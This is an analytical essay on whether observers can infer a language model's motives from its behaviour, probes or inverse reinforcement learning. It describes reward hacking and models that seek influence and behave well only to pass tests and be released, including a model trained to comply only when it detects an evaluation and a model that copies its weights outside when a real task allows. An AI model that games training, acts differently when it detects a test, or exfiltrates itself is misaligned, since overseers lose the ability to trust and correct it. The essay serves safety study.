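To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers let it attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is the training reward. It differs from the reward function that an observer tries to infer, which stands for what the trained model wants. (A model "wants" something here if a reward function for that thing predicts what it does.)

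Suppose a developer trains a model to write code, and the reward is the number of automatic tests the code passes plus a rating from a reward model. Training could produce three different kinds of model. A helper aims to give the user working code. A score-seeker aims for high reward. An influence-seeker pursues something unrelated to code, such as power over what happens years from now, and earns high reward because the developer will only release a model that does. Whenever the best code also earns the highest reward, all three write the same code and earn the same reward.

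| Situation | Helper | Score-seeker | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are sound | Correct code | Correct code | Correct code |
| Only wrong code passes a faulty test | Correct code | Wrong code | Wrong code |
| The developer offers high training reward for sabotage, and will retrain any model that accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

With sound tests, the developer can't tell the models apart, however many tasks it sets. The other two situations together distinguish them, because no two models respond the same way to both. But an influence-seeker that suspects a trap will also write correct code for the faulty test, so it matches the helper in every row. Faulty tests also give the other two models more training reward than the helper, so training favours them.

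### Why training leaves the choice to priors

The behavioural selection model, from December 2025, is a way to work out which motives training should produce. It treats a trained model as a collection of internal computations that make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Training strengthens the computations whose actions earn training reward. To judge a motive, we trace the chain of causes from the model's actions, through the tests passed, the training reward and influence over the released model's behaviour, to the effects of that influence. We then ask whether a computation that pursued this motive would strengthen itself.

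Three kinds of motive do as well as possible by this standard. The first is to get training reward or something close to it in the chain. The second is to bring about a distant result of being released, which leads the model to pursue training reward as a means. The third is a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing visible tests when coding and pleasing the reader in conversation, which together earn high reward in the situations that came up in training.

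Since all of these predict the same behaviour in training, the behaviour can't favour one over another. In terms of probability,

odds after training = odds before × P(behaviour | helper) / P(behaviour | influence-seeker).

If both motives predict the behaviour equally well, the fraction is 1, so an observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the helper still has the same odds after a million tasks.

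The answer then has to come from priors about which motives are likely to form. Models learn from human writing, often including descriptions of how the developer wants them to behave, which may make the helper's motive easy to form. A single motive that covers every situation may be simpler to represent than a patchwork. Distant goals that would make a model seek influence greatly outnumber the ways of wanting training reward, which favours influence-seekers. But an influence-seeker has to keep working out why a good score serves its goal, while a patchwork can act without that reasoning. These considerations favour different motives, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh them against each other.

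Selection is also less thorough than this argument assumes. Many models never try some of the cheats that would have raised their reward during training, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Developers also test models before release and retrain the ones that misbehave. This works against score-seekers, but an influence-seeker has a strong reason to pass the tests.

A 2026 clarification stressed that similar behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour later. A model that cheats on coding tests may want training reward, want to look successful, or have picked up a few narrow habits. A score-seeking model would probably find new ways to cheat as it became more capable, while narrow habits would be less likely to produce strategies unlike anything in training. The clarification also acknowledged a large gap in the theoretical model, which omits changes in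 motives after training, such as when an AI reflects on its motives or picks up new ones from other AIs.

### Recovering a reward from a model's answers

IRL applies to text if we treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. With β = 1 and no discounting, the earlier formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward becomes

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

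Adding this up over a whole answer cancels the values in between. If the end of the answer has a value of zero, then

total reward = log P(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

An answer that the model gives ten times as often as another therefore has 2.3 more total reward, but we can divide each answer's total among its tokens in infinitely many ways. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that training a model to reproduce example answers is equivalent to a form of IRL under standard assumptions. It then extracts a reward for each token from the trained model, using a chosen baseline to fix how the total is divided. These rewards can guide further training, but they provide no evidence about the model's motives beyond how often it gives each answer.

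*IR$^3$* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used IRL to audit models after training. Its method fits a separate reward network to a trained model, then searches that network for features associated with reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). A separate network is easier to analyse than a reward built from the model's own probabilities, but the reward it learns is still only one choice from a feasible set.

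Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Learning from Failures*. They trained several small language models to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' answers before and after training. For each of 20,000 pairs of answers, they assumed that the trained model's answer was the better one.

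Their method focuses on what they call failures, which are pairs of answers that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward is trained only on these pairs, under stricter conditions. The wide-margin version requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a larger margin. The Boltzmann version gives these pairs more weight or assumes a higher β for them. The method can identify failures from small differences in the fitted reward alone, or it can also use labels marking which answers are toxic.

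The table gives results for a model with 410 million parameters. The distance is unaffected by differences in scale or added constants, and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

| Method | Chance of scoring a preferred answer above a rejected one | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 89.4% | 0.686 |
| Boltzmann | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Wide margin, failures found with labels | 90.4% | 0.669 |
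| Boltzmann, failures found with labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Wide margin, failures found from small gaps | 89.8% | 0.850 |
| Boltzmann, failures found from small gaps | 92.2% | 0.822 |

Concentrating on failures made the reward better at telling answers apart. It was right on about 82 per cent of 10,000 human-labelled comments, against 77 per cent for the standard method. Training a new model on the recovered reward cut toxic answers to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the standard method and 4 per cent for the true reward.

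The claim that it recovers a more faithful reward is much less well supported. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the smallest distance from the true reward, up to 24 per cent below the standard methods. But in their figures, the two versions without labels have the largest distances, and going from 0.686 to 0.850 is an increase of 24 per cent. Only the versions that used toxicity labels came closer to the true reward, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive wouldn't have labels for it.

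Patel and colleagues also claim to reduce ambiguity, and they prove that their method shrinks the feasible set. It does this by tightening the conditions a reward must meet, without new evidence about the model. As in the two-streets example, requiring a margin can rule out a true reward that contains a tie, such as one that scores "a nice walk" and "a pleasant walk" the same. That would also explain how the method can get better at ordering answers while the reward it infers moves further from the true one. They acknowledge that their method may mistake ambiguous preferences for errors.

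The proof for the Boltzmann version has another problem. Giving some pairs more weight raises the total loss, so fewer rewards stay below any fixed limit, but doubling the weight of every pair would do the same without changing which reward fits best. Also, assuming a higher β can lower the loss. For a pair that the reward already orders correctly by a margin of 0.1, doubling β lowers the loss from 0.64 to 0.60.

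Even if we recovered the toxicity score perfectly, we would still not know what the models were pursuing. Models pursuing helpfulness, high scores or influence would all have learned to avoid toxic answers, so the same reward would fit all three.

Another way to make the problem manageable is to decide in advance what a model might care about. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical task, someone asks what you thought of their cake, which you privately rate at one to five stars, and you choose from eight replies such as "amazing" or "not terrible". The speaker is Boltzmann-rational, with a reward of

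w₁ × (being informative) + w₂ × (being kind) + w₃ × (seeming to have the right balance of the two).

Models that reasoned before answering gave more weight to being informative than to being kind. Telling a model to be kind or informative moved its weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions moved people's. In a separate set of eight training runs, most of the change in weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm. This approach gives definite answers because it allows only three goals, so a model that flattered people to gain influence would get a high weight on kindness.

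### Reading beliefs inside an agent

An observer who could read beliefs directly could tell the walker who expected roadworks on the right-hand street from the one who disliked that street. Researchers can try to read a language model's beliefs by training a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from fully open to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant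 difference.

They also built a tie between two equally short routes to the goal, one of which had a key on it that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. If we treated this as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two routes with β = 1, we would infer that the key was worth about 0.7 to the agent. But the agent might have favoured that route even without the key. Better evidence comes from another grid, where reaching a useless key required a detour. The agent took the key in only 17 per cent of runs, but 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A tie is a sensitive test for such influences because the agent can follow them without losing reward.

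To find out why the agent made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's suboptimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, so these moves could reflect an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

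Some of those matches would happen by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually shorten the path to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make a move look optimal almost half the time. The share of matches was 88 per cent on nearly open grids and 37 per cent in mazes, where often only one move is right. Both shares look better than chance, though the share in mazes is only modestly better. The real map also predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map (87 per cent against 83).

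Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses the information that a probe finds. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions the probes had read from had no effect.

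### The gap between beliefs and actions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined probes with IRL to ask whether an agent's actions fit its own beliefs and wants. They studied 3,194 decisions by the same OpenAI model on a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to get q, the probability the agent seemed to give to each state, and IRL to get g, the value it seemed to place on each state. For the IRL step, they assumed that the agent chose among next states by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

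Let g(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. The belief–action gap of the chosen action a is

R = max Σ q(s) g(s, b) − Σ q(s) g(s, a),

where the sums run over states and the maximum over actions b. It measures how much value the agent gives up compared with the best action given its beliefs. A second quantity, I, measures how much more it could gain by knowing the true state before choosing. R and I add up to the average regret of the chosen action.

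Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure that the goal is to its left and 30 per cent sure that it is to its right, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right 0.3, so R is 0.4 if the agent goes right. Knowing where the goal is would guarantee a value of 1, so I is 0.3.

Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities before the model reasoned, when they forced an immediate choice, and after it had reasoned.

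| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Average regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is right to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

They conclude that reasoning makes the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though those beliefs become less precise. The fall in R held for several values of β.

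Part of that fall could come from the loss of precision itself. In the example above, suppose the agent's belief blurs to 50–50 and it still goes right. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but R drops from 0.4 to 0, because both directions now have the same expected value, and I rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Average regret is less vulnerable to this, and it fell by much less than R. In states the probes hadn't seen in training, it dropped only from 0.700 to 0.670.

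The inferred values are also unreliable. They predicted 29 per cent of the agent's choices in new states before reasoning and 45 per cent after, while random guessing among the four actions would get 25 per cent. In a separate test on a four-room grid, the same kind of model predicted 45 per cent of the agent's actions but 96 per cent of the optimal ones. The agent's internal activity therefore contained much better information about the route than its actions showed. In three cases the agent walked into a wall after correctly reporting, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

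Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. When they gave the model reasoning it had written for a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the action from that other decision and 13 to 17 per cent to the action it had originally chosen. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push did.

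When behaviour doesn't distinguish between explanations, internal evidence can favour one over another, but the observer needs to show both that a probe can read a representation and that the representation affects the action. Neither study attempted the harder task of finding a hidden motive. The researchers had given the agents a goal, and the doubt was about how well the agents pursued it.

### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

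*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even if we knew what an AI system wanted, we might not be able to predict what it would do in a new environment. The proof assumes that the system chooses whatever it expects to give the highest reward, and that the observer can see those rewards. It also assumes that the system has a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effect of each decision in its training environment. The observer still doesn't know what the system believes would happen in other environments.

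The main example is a medical AI whose goal is for patients to recover. It chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have higher blood pressure. B cures all of these patients and A cures half, so giving them B instead of A cures an extra 20 per cent of all patients. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that raises blood pressure to the higher level.

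Nobody has seen how the treatments work at higher pressure in the other 60 per cent. The AI might believe that A would cure all of them and B none, which would put B 40 points behind (20 − 60 = −40). Or it might believe the reverse, which would put B 80 points ahead (20 + 60 = 80). Both beliefs fit the training data, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In this simple case, an observer can rule out A only if B's known advantage is larger than the share of patients whose response nobody has seen. If 70 per cent of patients had higher pressure in training and the cure rates were the same, B's advantage would be 35 points and the unseen share 30 points, so the AI would certainly choose B.

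The other theorems show that watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range. If the AI knows that something will change but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision. Small errors in the AI's beliefs about its training environment widen the range somewhat. In the medical example, allowing the AI's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 lowers the worst case for B from −40 points to about −55.

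Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to want something other than recovery that usually occurs with it. An observer who can't tell a helper from a score-seeker faces the same problem. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two goals are related, the AI's behaviour in training puts no limit on what it will prefer in the new clinic. If at least 90 per cent of recoveries also satisfy the AI's own goal, the worst case for B is −64 points, a bound still too loose to rule anything out here.

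These are limits on what behaviour alone can guarantee. They allow for every causal model that fits the data, including very strange ones. An observer who knows something about how blood pressure affects recovery can narrow the range. A forecast can also be uncertain but probably right.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Before releasing a model, developers can test it in many settings to try to find out what it will do in others. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that passing such tests can't certify a model's motives if the model may recognise that it is being tested. His theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite set of interactions, that the model's behaviour can depend on signs of testing, and that at least two possible sets of motives lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these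 assumptions, no result from the tests can tell those sets of motives apart.

The conclusion rests almost entirely on the third assumption. If two motives lead to the same behaviour on every test, the tests can't separate them, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. Recognition makes the assumption plausible, because a model that can spot a test can easily behave well in all of them and differently afterwards. Adding more recognisable tests won't expose it. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to follow the rules when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Because he trained it to do this, it isn't evidence about how often ordinary training produces such models.

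Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can still find violations and narrow down the possible motives. A single act of sabotage in a test rules out every motive that would never lead to it. If a motive would make a model misbehave in 1 per cent of tests, the model would pass 500 independent tests in a row only about once in 150 attempts, so a clean record is strong evidence against that motive. But it is no evidence against a motive that would lead to perfect behaviour in every test. To rule that motive out, a developer needs a setting where the possible motives would lead to different actions, as when the council blocks the walker's usual street, and where the model can't tell it is being tested.

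Making tests harder to recognise limits how far behaviour can change after release. Let I(Z; R) be the information that what the model sees, Z, gives it about whether it is in a test or in real use, R. (These letters have nothing to do with the belief–action gap.) If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most

√(2 I(Z; R)).

If the model could guess correctly at most 55 per cent of the time from a simple two-way clue, the limit would be about 10 percentage points. At 75 per cent, it would be about 51 points, and if the model always guessed correctly, there would be no limit.

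This bound limits the average difference but doesn't measure how serious the difference is. Suppose one real task in a thousand offers a chance to copy the model's weights to an outside computer, and no test does. A model that took every such chance would behave differently from how it behaved in tests in only 0.1 per cent of tasks, well within even the 10-point limit.
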